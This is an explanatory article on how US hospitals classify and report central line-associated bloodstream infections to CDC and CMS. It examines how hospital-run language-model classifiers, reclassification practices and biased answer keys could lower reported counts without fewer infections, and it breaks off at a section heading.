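# AI systems that measure the performance of the organisations deploying them: keeping infection reporting independent

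## How hospitals report the infections they are judged on, and where AI comes in

A healthcare-associated infection is one that a patient picks up during treatment, for example through a catheter or a surgical wound. In the United States, hospitals identify these infections among their own patients and report them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) through its National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans over 65, uses the reports to score hospitals publicly and to adjust what it pays them. Some hospitals now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read patients' records and propose which cases count, so they operate the software that produces the evidence used to judge them.

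Much of the research concerns central line-associated bloodstream infections (CLABSIs). A central line is a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. CDC's *Bloodstream Infection Event* (2026), the protocol that contains the current definition, estimates that 18,100 CLABSIs occur each year in American intensive care units and wards, after a 10% fall between 2023 and 2024.

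### From the chart to CMS

Every month the hospital enters each unit's CLABSIs in NHSN, along with how many days patients spent there and on how many of those days they had a central line. If it found no infections, it must tick a box to say so. CMS has required this for intensive care units since 2011, for medical and surgical wards since 2015, and for all oncology units since January 2026. According to CDC's *Operational Guidance for Acute Care Hospitals to Report Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection* (2025), a hospital has four and a half months after each quarter ends to complete its data. CDC then calculates the hospital's score and passes it to CMS. The hospital can still edit its entries in NHSN after the deadline, but CMS does not receive the changes.

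Infection preventionists, who are hospital employees, review charts against the federal criteria and decide what to report. CDC's *National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN) Patient Safety Component Manual* (2025) allows other staff to screen laboratory results and notes for possible cases, but the infection preventionist must make the final determination. CMS does not repeat that review when it calculates scores, so unless there is an audit, it bases payment on the preventionist's determinations. Each hospital has 30 days to check CMS's calculation, but according to CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, it cannot use that time to correct the number of infections it reported.

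### One positive blood culture, step by step

Suppose a man enters intensive care on 1 June and doctors place a central line on 2 June. On 8 June he develops a fever and a new cough. On 9 June a nurse draws blood, and the laboratory grows *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium common in hospitals. That culture is a candidate event, which somebody has to classify as reportable or not. The decision takes roughly five steps under CDC's rules.

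1. The organism. *Pseudomonas* is a recognised pathogen, so one positive blood specimen is enough. Skin bacteria such as *Staphylococcus epidermidis* are on CDC's list of "common commensals", and for an adult those need the same organism from two separate blood draws on the same or consecutive days, plus a fever above 38.0°C, chills or low blood pressure. A single positive specimen of a commensal counts as contamination. This step is a lookup in a published list.
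2. The infection window. All the elements of the definition must fall within seven days: the day of the first positive test, the three days before it and the three days after, here 6 to 12 June. The date of the first element inside the window becomes the "date of event". For a recognised pathogen the culture is the only element, so the date is 9 June. This is calendar arithmetic, though for a commensal someone must also find the dated fever or chills in the chart.
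3. The day of admission. If the date of event falls on the first or second day in hospital, or in the two days before, the infection was present on admission and is not the hospital's. From the third day onwards it is. The ninth of June is day nine. More arithmetic.
4. The line. It must end at or near the heart or in one of the great vessels, and staff must use it to give fluids, draw blood or monitor the circulation. It becomes eligible on its third calendar day, counting from its first use on an inpatient unit, and stays eligible until the day after removal. Here that means from 4 June. Given decent device records, a computer can settle this too.
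5. Another source. If the bacteria reached the blood from an infection elsewhere in the body, the case is a secondary bloodstream infection and not a CLABSI.

The fifth step requires most of the judgement. To call the infection secondary, the preventionist must first show that the patient meets a complete NHSN definition for an infection at the other site. The blood culture must then be linked to that site in one of two ways. Either it shares an organism with a specimen from the site, and the nurse drew the blood within an attribution period of 14 to 17 days, or the blood culture is itself one of the elements of the site's definition. The second way can be used for pneumonia. In a CDC example very close to this patient, fever, new cough, a new and persistent infiltrate (a shadow on the chest image), and *Pseudomonas* in the blood meet the definition of pneumonia with a secondary bloodstream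 infection.

The man's case depends on how his chest images are read. If the radiologist wrote "new opacity, fluid or early pneumonia" on 9 June and "little change" three days later, one careful reader will find a new and persistent infiltrate and another will find fluid. The hospital has a CLABSI to report only on the second reading. None of the infection measures in the CMS payment programmes covers hospital-acquired pneumonia, so the first reading removes the case from the hospital's score.

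The criteria are a surveillance definition, a fixed set of rules for counting infections, and the result can differ from a doctor's diagnosis. CDC describes a patient with an abscess around a feeding tube and *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood. Many doctors would suspect that the abscess caused the bloodstream infection. But if nobody cultured the abscess, there is no organism to match to the one in the blood, and the bloodstream infection counts as primary. If the patient had an eligible central line, it would be a CLABSI. A physician's note blaming the abscess would not change the classification, because CDC accepts a physician's diagnosis as evidence only where the definition for that infection site includes it, and only the definitions for ear and upper respiratory infections do.

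A few other exclusions apply. If the patient has been on an artificial heart or an external heart-lung circuit for more than two days, the hospital still reports the infection, but it does not count towards the CLABSI score. The same applies to certain infections with gut organisms in patients who have very few white blood cells or have had a recent stem-cell transplant. Infections in patients who inject something into their own line are also excluded, but only if staff wrote in the notes that they observed or suspected an injection, and a description that only hints at one does not qualify.

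### The score and the money

CMS compares hospitals by their standardized infection ratio, or SIR:

SIR = infections reported ÷ infections predicted

CDC predicts the number of infections using a statistical model of national data that adjusts for differences between hospitals, such as the types of unit they have. A hospital that reports 6 CLABSIs against a prediction of 8 has an SIR of 0.75, which is better than predicted. CDC does not calculate an SIR when the prediction is below one, because the result would be too imprecise, but a single infection can still change the ratio substantially when the prediction is just above one. A hospital that reports 2 CLABSIs against a prediction of 1.6 has an SIR of 1.25. Reclassifying one of the two as secondary to pneumonia lowers the SIR to 0.63, which changes the hospital's result from worse than predicted to better.

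The SIR affects payment through the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program. CMS's summary of the payment rule now in force, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), lists no changes to the programme for the current fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. The programme has six measures, and five of them, including CLABSI, come from NHSN. CMS converts each result into a z-score (how many standard deviations the hospital is from the average, with extreme values limited) and averages the six scores with equal weight. Hospitals above the 75th percentile, the worst quarter, lose 1% of their Medicare fee-for-service payments for the whole year. The *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, cites CMS's estimate that 721 of 2,891 hospitals will be in that group this year.

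The 1% cut applies only to fee-for-service inpatient payments, which CMS makes directly to the hospital for each stay. A hospital with $200 million of Medicare revenue would lose $2 million if all of it came from these payments. More than half of Medicare's beneficiaries now belong to Medicare Advantage, where private insurers pay the hospital and the cut does not apply. If half the $200 million came that way, the hospital would lose $1 million. Any hospital over the threshold pays the full penalty, however narrowly it exceeds it, so one disputed culture could decide whether a hospital close to the threshold loses the whole sum.

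CLABSIs count a second time in the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, under which CMS withholds 2% of every participating hospital's base payments, about $1.9 billion in total in fiscal 2027, and redistributes the money according to a broader performance score. A hospital with $200 million in base payments would have $4 million withheld and might get back more or less than that. HFMA reports that about 52% of hospitals should get back more than CMS withholds. A hospital that submits no quality data loses a quarter of its annual payment increase under a third programme, Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting.

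### What the AI tools do

Hospitals automated the easy part of infection reporting some time ago. *Can AI Improve Infection Prevention in Hospitals?* (Mason, 2026) describes how the electronic record system raises an alert when a patient with a central line has a positive blood culture, and an infection preventionist then checks the chart against the definition. Language models are now starting to help with this review. They can search days of free-text notes for a cough or an infiltrate, summarise what they find and propose a classification under the NHSN criteria.

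Language models appeal to hospitals because they save time. Guillermo Rodriguez Nava, an infectious disease physician at the University of Colorado whom Mason interviewed, estimates that a review takes perhaps five minutes with a language model and an hour without one. At that rate, a hospital with 200 candidate events a year would spend about 17 hours reviewing them instead of 200. Many hospitals are also short of staff to do the reviews. Becker's Hospital Review's *Lower infection prevention staffing linked to HAI rates* covers a pilot study in which nearly 80% of participating hospitals had too few infection preventionists. Reviewing cases also keeps these staff off the wards, where they might prevent infections. Mason writes that many hospital systems are already deploying their own tools, but doesn't say how many.

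Opinions differ on how much of the decision to hand over to AI. In Infection Control Today's *AI in Infection Prevention* (2026), the consultant Bassel Molaeb would let AI do the routine work while preventionists validate the data and apply the definitions. Rodriguez Nava also wants people to double-check the tools, and wants more validation before they are widely used, but expects that preventionists will eventually need to review only the cases that the AI marks as infections.

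What that second arrangement would do to the count depends on the kind of error the tool makes. Researchers measure errors against a reference standard, a set of answers that they treat as correct. Here are invented results for 200 candidate events, of which 40 really meet the definition:

| | Meets the definition | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls it a CLABSI | 36 | 16 | 52 |
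| Tool clears it | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool catches, 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, 144 of 160, also 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real, 36 of 52, or 69%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are truly negative, 144 of 148, or 97%. Both predictive values depend on how common real cases are. If only 10 of the 200 were real, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 32%.

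If preventionists check only the 52 flagged cases and make no mistakes, they will remove the 16 false alarms but never open the charts of the 4 missed infections. They will report 36 CLABSIs instead of 40, missing a tenth of the infections despite a negative predictive value of 97%. This workflow is also hard to reconcile with CDC's requirement that a preventionist make the final determination, unless clearing a case counts only as screening.

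### The measured party holds the instrument

Infection preventionists have always had a conflict of interest, because they work for the hospital whose payments depend on their answers, and a hospital can lower its count by classifying cases differently as well as by preventing infections. Human reviewers exercise discretion chart by chart. With a language model, much of that discretion moves into a few decisions that apply to every chart: which model to use, what instructions to give it, how to handle doubtful cases, and whose corrections prevail. The hospital makes all of these decisions and employs the people who supervise the result. The count can become biased without anyone intending it. A false alarm takes staff time and may cost money, so someone complains about it, while a missed infection causes no trouble to anyone in the office. A hospital that adjusts its tool in response to complaints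 will therefore tend to make it miss more infections. But automation could also make the count more trustworthy, because an outsider can inspect a written configuration more easily than the habits of a dozen reviewers. Whether automation makes the count more or less trustworthy depends on measurement independence, which means that the party being judged cannot steer the counting of its own outcomes.

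The same problem can arise wherever an organisation uses its own AI to sort the cases its regulator will judge it on, such as when a bank classifies customer complaints. Infection reporting is the best place to study it because an outsider can work out what the answer should have been. CDC revises the definitions every year and publishes them with dozens of worked cases. In published audits, outsiders reread the charts and compare their findings with what the hospital reported. CDC's chart-review form has boxes for the reason a positive blood culture was not a CLABSI, including contamination and an alternative source. The payments also give hospitals a known reason to prefer one answer to the other.

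## Finding where the count can fall without fewer infections

Anyone who sets up or evaluates a classifier should start by following a single case from the bedside to CMS and looking for each point where it could drop out. One example is the man who entered intensive care on 1 June and had *Pseudomonas* in his blood on 9 June. Whether his infection is reported as a CLABSI depends mostly on what happens before any software processes his chart: which tests staff ran on the day he arrived, whether anyone drew blood on the ninth, when he had a chest X-ray and what his doctors wrote about it. A classifier can use only the tests and notes that exist, so it can apply CDC's criteria correctly and still produce a count that is too low.

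Nobody knows how often hospitals lower their counts on purpose. *Perceptions of Health Care–Associated Infection Metrics by Infection Control Experts* (Schrank, Branch-Elliman and colleagues, 2023) reports a late-2019 survey of experts at 43 American institutions. Thirty-six of them believed that hospitals or their staff intentionally manipulate published infection rates, and 28 thought CLABSI reporting was open to manipulation. Most worked at academic hospitals, and they were giving opinions rather than reporting cases they had seen.

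### Cultures on the day of admission

The main official statement on these practices is *Adherence to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s (CDC’s) Infection Definitions*, a joint reminder to hospitals from CDC and CMS. It is undated, but the federal health department's Office of Inspector General dates it to October 2015 in *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017). The two agencies wrote it after receiving anecdotal reports that some hospitals were deliberately leaving infections out of their reports, though they said they had no evidence of a widespread problem. They described superiors overruling preventionists, as well as two ways of using tests to keep the count down, which the inspector general calls overculturing and underculturing.

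Overculturing means ordering cultures for patients who have no symptoms, typically on admission. Most come back negative, but the hospital can use a positive one to argue that an infection that appeared many days later was already present when the patient arrived. The agencies give the example of a urine culture from a patient with no sign of a urinary infection.

The current rules block the crudest version of this. According to CDC's *Identifying Healthcare-associated Infections (HAI) for NHSN Surveillance* (2026), an infection that was present on admission must meet the full definition before it can affect how the hospital counts later ones, and a positive urine culture alone does not meet it. But in one of CDC's worked examples, a fever and a heavy growth of *E. coli* are enough for a urinary infection. The patient can even have measured the fever at home in the two days before admission,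 provided a health professional writes it in the chart. If the same organism then turns up in the blood within the attribution period, the bloodstream infection counts as secondary and the hospital has no CLABSI to report.

Blood cultures on admission can remove more infections from the count. Once a patient has a primary bloodstream infection, CDC counts no new one for 14 days, even if the first was present on admission. Suppose a culture on 1 June had grown *E. coli* with no other source. The 14 days would run to 14 June, and the preventionist would add the *Pseudomonas* of 9 June to the first event as a second organism. It would not count as a CLABSI, even though the organism is different and the line went in a day after the first culture. The rule spares a hospital from reporting one lingering infection several times. But any positive blood culture on admission that meets the criteria,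 whether or not a doctor had a reason to order it, also keeps that patient's new bloodstream infections out of the CLABSI count for two weeks.

A classifier should close part of this gap, because it can check dates and symptoms more consistently than a tired reviewer and can reject a claim that rests on a urine culture alone. It would not prevent overculturing. Unless someone asks it to look for the reason, the software can't distinguish a culture that a doctor ordered out of clinical concern from one that came from a standing order for every new patient. An admission form that prompts every nurse to ask about recent fevers would supply the symptom that the definition also requires.

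### What Medicare's billing records show

The best attempt to measure present-on-admission gaming uses hospital bills. In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals for treating certain infections acquired there, but it kept paying for the same infections if they were present on admission. In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati asked whether hospitals were billing infections acquired there as present on admission. They counted CLABSIs and urinary infections from catheters in hospital stays from 2009 and 2010, using a random 5% sample of Medicare patients.

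The researchers could not see which infections were really present on admission, so they compared states. Eight states, including New York, Florida and Massachusetts, already required hospitals to report adverse events in detail, with at least two of the following: the patient's record or billing number, a full description, and the cause. After adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and earlier admissions, hospitals in these states billed for about 12 fewer present-on-admission infections per 10,000 stays than hospitals elsewhere, and about 5 more hospital-acquired ones. Yet they scored better on nearly every measure of care, so they should have had fewer hospital-acquired infections and been at least as good at spotting infections on arrival. Sicker patients in the other states could explain higher rates of both kinds there, but not a higher rate of present-on-admission infections together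 with a lower rate of hospital-acquired ones.

From the gap, Bastani and colleagues estimated that hospitals in the less strict states billed 10,817 hospital-acquired infections a year as present on admission, out of 58,520, or 18.5%. The cost to Medicare was about $200 million. The estimate is low in one respect, since it assumes that the strict states had no misreporting at all. It also depends on the adjustment for patients' health having worked. And most of the cases were urinary infections. The CLABSI share was 1,561, with a 95% confidence interval from 99 to 3,023, so for CLABSIs alone the study can barely rule out a negligible problem. (They still account for $173 million of the cost, because one CLABSI is so expensive to treat.)

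This evidence is about billing and applies only partly to NHSN. Billing coders worked from doctors' notes, while infection preventionists use CDC's definitions and look at the whole chart. The study also predates the penalties that hospitals face now. It doesn't establish cheating, and Bayati said of that question in Waikar (2019), *Why Hospitals Underreport the Number of Patients They Infect*, "we didn't test this." Hospital staff told the researchers that coders have no medical training, that notes are often sparse and that different agencies define the same infection differently. Earlier chart reviews conflicted. One at the University of Michigan found 18 of 80 urinary infections wrongly billed as present on admission, whereas a national review of a few hundred records found very little misreporting.

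The link between the numbers and the demands on the people reporting them does carry over. Requiring details that would let someone trace the patient made a significant difference, while merely having a state reporting system did not.

Hospital staff in the same study made two remarks that bear directly on AI. One was about billing software that fills in the higher-paying diagnosis and leaves the coder to change it. A coder with an unclear chart can leave the entry alone without ever deciding to misreport. A language model that proposes classifications for a preventionist to accept works the same way if it marks doubtful cases as not reportable by default. The other remark was that the hospital, which had spent heavily on accurate coding, encouraged doctors to take cultures from every new patient. The 2015 reminder warned against doing this when patients have no symptoms, but the hospital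 regarded it as good practice, so it is probably a mistake to look only for people who think they are gaming the system.

### Blood that nobody draws

Underculturing, the reverse, means avoiding a test that a patient's symptoms call for, because a positive result would be reportable. On 9 June the man has a fever. If his doctor starts a broad-spectrum antibiotic without sending blood to the laboratory, there is no positive culture, alert or candidate event. He may also get worse care, because the doctor cannot match the antibiotic to the organism without a culture. CDC and CMS had heard that some hospitals discouraged such tests.

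The count can also fall in subtler ways, through how staff take blood for culture. In *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, Schrank and Madaline (2025) debate a proposed replacement for the CLABSI measure that would count positive blood cultures from the fourth hospital day onwards, mostly regardless of where the bacteria came from. One argument against it is that hospitals would draw too little blood for bacteria to grow, or give antibiotics before taking the sample. Those tactics would also lower the CLABSI count, and a CDC rule makes the second somewhat more effective. Some laboratories have rapid tests that identify bacteria directly in blood without growing them, but CDC tells hospitals to use the culture result instead if staff also took blood for culture between two days before and one day after the rapid test. A culture that fails to grow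 because the patient has already had antibiotics can therefore override a positive rapid test.

Taking fewer cultures can also be good medicine, because skin bacteria contaminate some samples and lead to unnecessary treatment, so underculturing is hard to prove from any one chart.

A classifier doesn't close this gap, and its test results wouldn't reveal the problem. Researchers score these tools on candidate events, and a patient without a culture never becomes one. If a hospital halved its blood cultures, the tool's sensitivity could stay at 90% while the count dropped sharply. Schrank and Madaline want hospitals to report the number of blood cultures they take alongside the number of infections, and the same figure should accompany any classifier's output. A language model could also search the notes for patients who had a fever and new antibiotics but no culture. The hospital would have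 to be willing to run that search even though every patient it found could add to the count.

Hospitals can also miss infections that begin around discharge. A CLABSI that begins on the day a patient leaves, or the day after, still counts toward the discharging hospital's total, but CDC does not require the hospital to look for it. If the patient has a positive culture at a second hospital, the first will learn of it only if someone tells it, and software that reads only the first hospital's records can't detect it.

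### Finding another source in time

CDC's *FAQs* on bloodstream infections make CLABSI the default classification once there is a positive culture and an eligible line, so the infection counts against the hospital if evidence of another source is missing. Laboratories can take days to finalise a culture, and by then the seven-day window for documenting another source may have nearly closed.

*Reducing central line-associated bloodstream infections (CLABSI) by improved identification of primary infection* (Bischoff, Kieta and colleagues, 2024) describes how infection preventionists at five North Carolina hospitals began reviewing cases earlier, checking every preliminary result, such as the first look at bacteria under a microscope, within 24 hours. If a case looked like a possible CLABSI, they contacted the medical team, discussed where else the bacteria might have come from, and suggested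 further tests or notes. From April 2022 to September 2023, they reviewed 711 events this way and escalated 313.

The team found another source for the infection in 29 of the 186 potential CLABSIs, which left 157. In the units whose results are public, the count fell from 110 to 93. Without the reassignments, the hospitals would have reported all 186 over the same 18 months. The entire 15.6% reduction is therefore reclassification, and the number of bloodstream infections per patient with a central line stayed the same. CMS ranks hospitals against each other, so a hospital with such a programme will rank above an identical hospital without one.

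Twelve of the 29 patients turned out to have pneumonia under the definition and six had infected burns. If those were the real sources, the new count was more accurate than the old one. But how the team reached that count matters. Bischoff and colleagues list 28 interventions. Eleven imaging studies and one culture from a site with pus produced new information about the patients, some of which may have changed their treatment. In six cases a doctor documented starting or continuing treatment for pneumonia, and in ten someone added or clarified details about a wound, symptoms, use of the line or an injection into it. Up to 16 of the 28 interventions may therefore have changed only the chart.

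The imaging is the hard part to judge. If a patient has bacteria in his blood and nobody knows why, a prompt chest scan improves diagnosis. If his doctors have already settled on pneumonia and are treating it, a scan they order before 12 June only because the window closes that day can improve the score but not his care. It costs money, exposes him to radiation and gives them no information they would act on. The paper describes the scans as warranted but doesn't report how many changed a patient's care, which would distinguish scans that improved diagnosis from those that improved only the score. An accurate note about an infected wound also improves the score, which is fine in itself because the count should reflect what the doctors saw.

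The more serious objection is that the team looked only for reasons why apparent CLABSIs were something else. The paper reports no case in which a query turned a supposed pneumonia into a CLABSI. The University of Colorado Hospital ran a similar programme from May 2023, which *Leveraging Preliminary Blood Culture Reports at an Academic Medical Center* (Hudziec, Rice and colleagues, 2025) calls a CLABSI reduction strategy. In 26.5% of the cases there, reviewers saw signs of another source and asked the doctors to consider more imaging, cultures or documentation.

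AI greatly reduces the staff time this takes. In North Carolina, each escalated case took about 56 minutes of staff time, based on a sample of 39. At that rate, all 313 cases would have taken roughly 290 hours, or ten hours for each CLABSI removed. A model that can determine whether a patient meets the definition of pneumonia can also identify which element is missing and when the window closes, and draft the message to the doctor. It could do so for every positive culture on the night the first result arrives. If the hospital's doctors also use AI to write their notes, the missing phrase could become part of the template, and the classifier would then find wording that another of the hospital's tools had added to the chart.

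A hospital that wants the diagnostic benefit without biasing the count could save each chart as it stood when the alert fired, classify both that version and the final one, and log every query in between. The difference between the two counts would show how much of any improvement came from the queries. The hospital could also have the tool query secondary infections as rigorously as CLABSIs.

### The hospitals' complaint

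Hospitals reply that CDC's definitions make them report infections that did not come from a line. In *Increasing Misattribution of Bacteremia as CLABSIs by NHSN Definitions*, Ellsworth, Ausborn and colleagues (2023) re-examined 282 CLABSIs from 2019 to 2023 at a large hospital in Houston. Trained infection preventionists had classified each case strictly by the rules. Two epidemiologists with infectious disease training then reviewed the cases using clinical judgment and found another possible source in 122 (43%), including pneumonia in 33 and gastrointestinal infections in 28. The proportion of cases with another possible source rose over the period.

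*National Healthcare Safety Network… we need to talk…* (Ellsworth, Ostrosky and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the same review, gives persuasive examples. Some patients on ventilators had new infiltrates, pus in their airways and raised white cell counts but did not meet the pneumonia definition. They had no confirmatory chest image inside the window because their doctors had no clinical use for one. Other patients had heart-valve growths visible on ultrasound and compatible bacteria in the blood, but did not meet the endocarditis definition because of the type of organism or the timing. Intubated patients can't report the symptoms that some definitions require. When a missing scan counts against a hospital's score, an early-notification programme starts to look like a justified way for the hospital to protect itself.

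CDC has relaxed its rules somewhat. According to its *2026 PSC Summary Overview*, the window for bone infections is now 21 days instead of seven, which makes it easier to attribute a bloodstream infection to a bone infection.

But the Houston review can't show that the definitions overcount on balance. The reviewers found only possible sources, and they examined only cases that were already in the count. A line infection that a preventionist had wrongly attributed to pneumonia would not have been among the 282. The letter acknowledges that such errors happen too. *A comparison of National Healthcare Safety Network surveillance definitions to physician review* checked for both kinds of error, and found 14% false negatives and 9% false positives when physicians' judgement was the standard. In 6 of the 20 missed cases, the infection had been attributed to pneumonia under the rules on the basis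 of a chest image alone.

If a count wrongly includes some cases and leaves out others, correcting only one kind of error can make the total less accurate. Suppose a group of hospitals has 100 real line infections, and the definitions wrongly add 20 cases and leave out 20 real ones, so the count is 100. If careful work then removes 15 of the wrongly added cases, the count falls to 85, even though every correction is right and the number of real infections is still 100.

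Ellsworth and colleagues propose, among other changes, that a doctor's documented judgement should decide the case when imaging or cultures are unobtainable. This is clinically reasonable, but it would reduce the most contested step in the process to finding one sentence, written by a hospital employee, which a language model can do in seconds. CDC's refusal to accept most physician diagnoses surely misclassifies some patients, but it keeps part of the decision outside the hospital's control, and automation makes that protection more valuable.

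In the current attribution step, a classifier could stop a reviewer from dismissing a case as "probably pneumonia" by requiring a dated infiltrate and the other elements. However, *Automating surveillance for healthcare-associated infections* notes that automated systems usually judge the line and the organism well, but that ruling an infection at another site in or out is challenging and sometimes impossible. Language models can read free text that older software could not, but they cannot recover observations missing from the record or independently check the ones it contains.

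### Days with a central line

The last way to lower the score is to overcount line-days, the days on which patients had a central line, without changing the infection count. CDC's prediction, the denominator of the SIR, rises with line-days, so a hospital that overcounts them looks safer than it is. For the hospital with 2 CLABSIs against a prediction of 1.6, overstating line-days by 10% would lower the SIR only from 1.25 to 1.14. Getting it below 1 would take an overstatement of more than 25%, so overcounting line-days has a weak effect compared with reclassifying an infection.

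Catheter-days are easy to miscount. *Variations in catheter-related bloodstream infections rates based on local practices* reports that infection-control departments interpret the criteria for counting them differently, but that the expected effect on rates is smaller. Under CDC's rules, a line counts towards the denominator from the first day it is present on the unit, but it becomes eligible for a CLABSI only after staff have started to use it there. An implanted port that nobody touches therefore adds to the predicted infections every day but cannot produce a reportable one. The rules allow this, but they do not allow a hospital to keep counting a catheter until the end of the week if it was removed on Tuesday. When the HHS Office of Inspector General examined CMS's checks in 2017, the checks covered the number of infections but not the catheter-days.

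A tool that only classifies infections does not affect any of this. If the hospital also uses a language model to count lines from the notes, the errors are likely to favour the hospital, because doctors often copy yesterday's note forward and the words "central line in place" can stay in the notes after the line is removed. Insertion and removal times in the device record are a better source, and ordinary software can add them up.

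## Choosing the answer key: how far experts agree

The invented example of 200 candidate events depended on knowing which 40 really met the definition, and nobody in a real hospital knows that. A CLABSI is whatever meets CDC's criteria when someone applies them to a chart, so no laboratory test can identify one. Anyone who wants to score a tool first has to decide whose answers to treat as correct.

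A hospital has four realistic choices for the answer key. It can use the infections it reported in past years, have its own preventionists reread the charts without seeing those reports, ask an outside panel to apply the NHSN rules, or ask doctors what they think caused each infection. The choice matters because trained people disagree about these cases far more than you would guess from the published rates.

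### How often trained reviewers agree

Keller, Linkin and colleagues (2013), in *Variations in Identification of Healthcare-Associated Infections*, sent six short written cases to infection preventionists and hospital epidemiologists, the specialists who study how infections spread in hospitals. The 113 people who replied had to decide whether each case met an NHSN definition. On average they got 61.1% right, and on the hardest case only 27.3% did. According to Infectious Disease News' *Disparities exist in HAI definitions* (2013), the cases included a CLABSI, a pneumonia in a patient on a ventilator and a surgical infection. People with a nursing or medical background did somewhat better, but preventionists did no better than the others. Australian infection prevention staff had similar trouble in *Differences in identifying healthcare associated infections using clinical vignettes*, where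 between 53% and 75% answered correctly on six of the seven cases. (The seventh was an easy one, included as a check, and everyone got it right.)

Experts often disagree about real charts, which are longer and messier than test cases. In *Implementing an Internal CLABSI Validation Program*, DiBiase, Teal and colleagues (2024) drew 64 cultures at random from a year's 1,658 positive blood cultures at the University of North Carolina's hospital. Two more of the hospital's eight inpatient infection preventionists reviewed each culture, and both agreed with the original classification for 65.6% of them. The most common disagreement was over whether the bloodstream infection came from an infection elsewhere in the body, followed by how to apply the rule that stops a hospital counting a repeat infection.

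Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. When most cases are plainly negative, two reviewers will agree on most of them whatever they do with the rest. Malpiedi, Hota and colleagues (2011), in *Interobserver Variability in Bloodstream Infection Determinations Using National Healthcare Safety Network Definitions*, had two experienced preventionists independently classify 1,009 episodes of positive blood cultures from 14 hospitals. One found 90 CLABSIs and the other 93, so anyone comparing the totals would have thought they agreed. Mostly they had picked different patients:

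| | Reviewer 2: CLABSI | Reviewer 2: not CLABSI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: CLABSI | 28 | 62 | 90 |
| Reviewer 1: not CLABSI | 65 | 854 | 919 |
| Total | 93 | 916 | 1,009 |

They gave the same answer in 28 + 854 = 882 episodes, or 87.4%. But suppose each had handed out the same number of CLABSI labels at random. They would still have agreed on about 8 CLABSIs (90 × 93 ÷ 1,009) and 834 non-CLABSIs (919 × 916 ÷ 1,009), which is 83.5% of the episodes. The kappa statistic measures how far reviewers improve on that chance level:

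kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa here is (0.874 − 0.835) ÷ (1 − 0.835), or about 0.24, though the researchers report 0.23. In more than half of the 127 disputed CLABSIs, the other reviewer had called the infection secondary.

Other studies found agreement that was better, but still not good. In DiGiorgio, Vinski and colleagues' *Single-center study of interrater agreement* (2014), pairs of preventionists reviewed 165 cultures and agreed with a kappa of 0.56. Small differences in kappa mean little, because it also depends on how common the infection is in the sample.

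Some of the disagreement is error. Mayer, Weir and colleagues (2011), in *Use of Electronic Reporting and Annotations by Infection Preventionists*, had four or five preventionists read each of 114 records. The readers agreed unanimously on a CLABSI in 9 records and on no CLABSI in 55, and they split on the other 50. Even preventionists from hospitals that took part in NHSN broke explicit rules, and those errors led to underreporting. The rest of the disagreement was about secondary infections. At least one reader saw another source in 103 of the 114 records, but a majority did so in only 14. Whoever writes the answer key can correct the rule errors by checking the manual, but the manual won't settle cases where the chart supports two readings.

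### What a tool learns from past reports

A hospital's past reports are the easiest answer key to obtain, since they already exist for every case, but they include the hospital's past mistakes. Suppose 100 of a hospital's candidate events truly met the definition and it reported 80 of them. This gap is realistic, since the home-infusion study described below cites state health department audits in which hospitals had caught 83% of CLABSIs. Compare a tool that copies the hospital perfectly with one that finds every real infection and raises no false alarms.

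| | Copies the hospital | Finds every infection |
|---|---|---|
| Cases it calls CLABSI | 80 | 100 |
| Sensitivity against past reports | 100% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value against past reports | 100% | 80% |
| Real infections it misses | 20 | 0 |

When scored against the hospital's reports, the copy gets a perfect score but misses 20 infections. The accurate tool appears to raise 20 false alarms, and staff who try to fix them by rewording its instructions will teach it to miss the same 20 infections. If the hospital has always attributed infections to pneumonia too readily, the tool will do the same on every chart, and its high agreement with the reports would look like evidence of accuracy.

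Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used this kind of key in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*. They tested a model on 5,299 operations at Stanford, taking as their "gold standard" the 146 surgical infections that the hospital's preventionists had found. The model flagged all 146, so the paper reports 100% sensitivity and says the tool would save work without adding any risk of missed infections. But the result shows only that the model missed nothing the preventionists had caught. The model also flagged 1,576 other patients, who counted as false positives because the hospital had not recorded an infection. The researchers reread 50 of these cases, looking for patterns in the errors. Even if all 50 were false alarms, a random sample of that size could not rule out that some 6% of the 1,576, or about 90 patients, had infections the hospital had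 overlooked.

A common fix is to have experts rejudge the cases where the tool and the old reports disagree. *The best of both worlds* describes a tool for urinary infections from catheters that combines fixed rules with a language model. Its measured sensitivity rose from 90.0% to 93.6% and its specificity from 93.5% to 98.6% after experts reviewed its apparent errors. The corrections may all have been right, but this method can only raise a score, because nobody rereads the cases where the tool and the hospital made the same mistake. The tool that copies the hospital perfectly would never disagree with it, so experts would never review its 20 missed infections.

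Past reports are also a poor basis for comparing hospitals, because each hospital has its own reporting habits. Lin, Hota and colleagues (2010), in *Quality of traditional surveillance for public reporting of nosocomial bloodstream infection rates*, ran one computer algorithm over records from 20 intensive care units at four medical centres. The centre whose preventionists reported the lowest rate, 2.4 infections per 1,000 line-days, had the highest rate by the algorithm, 12.6. The algorithm was cruder than a human reader and found far more infections at every centre, so 12.6 is probably too high. But it applied the same rules at every centre, so the reversal is strong evidence that the preventionists did not. A vendor that tuned one tool to each centre's reports would preserve the preventionists' ranking.

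### Rereading the charts

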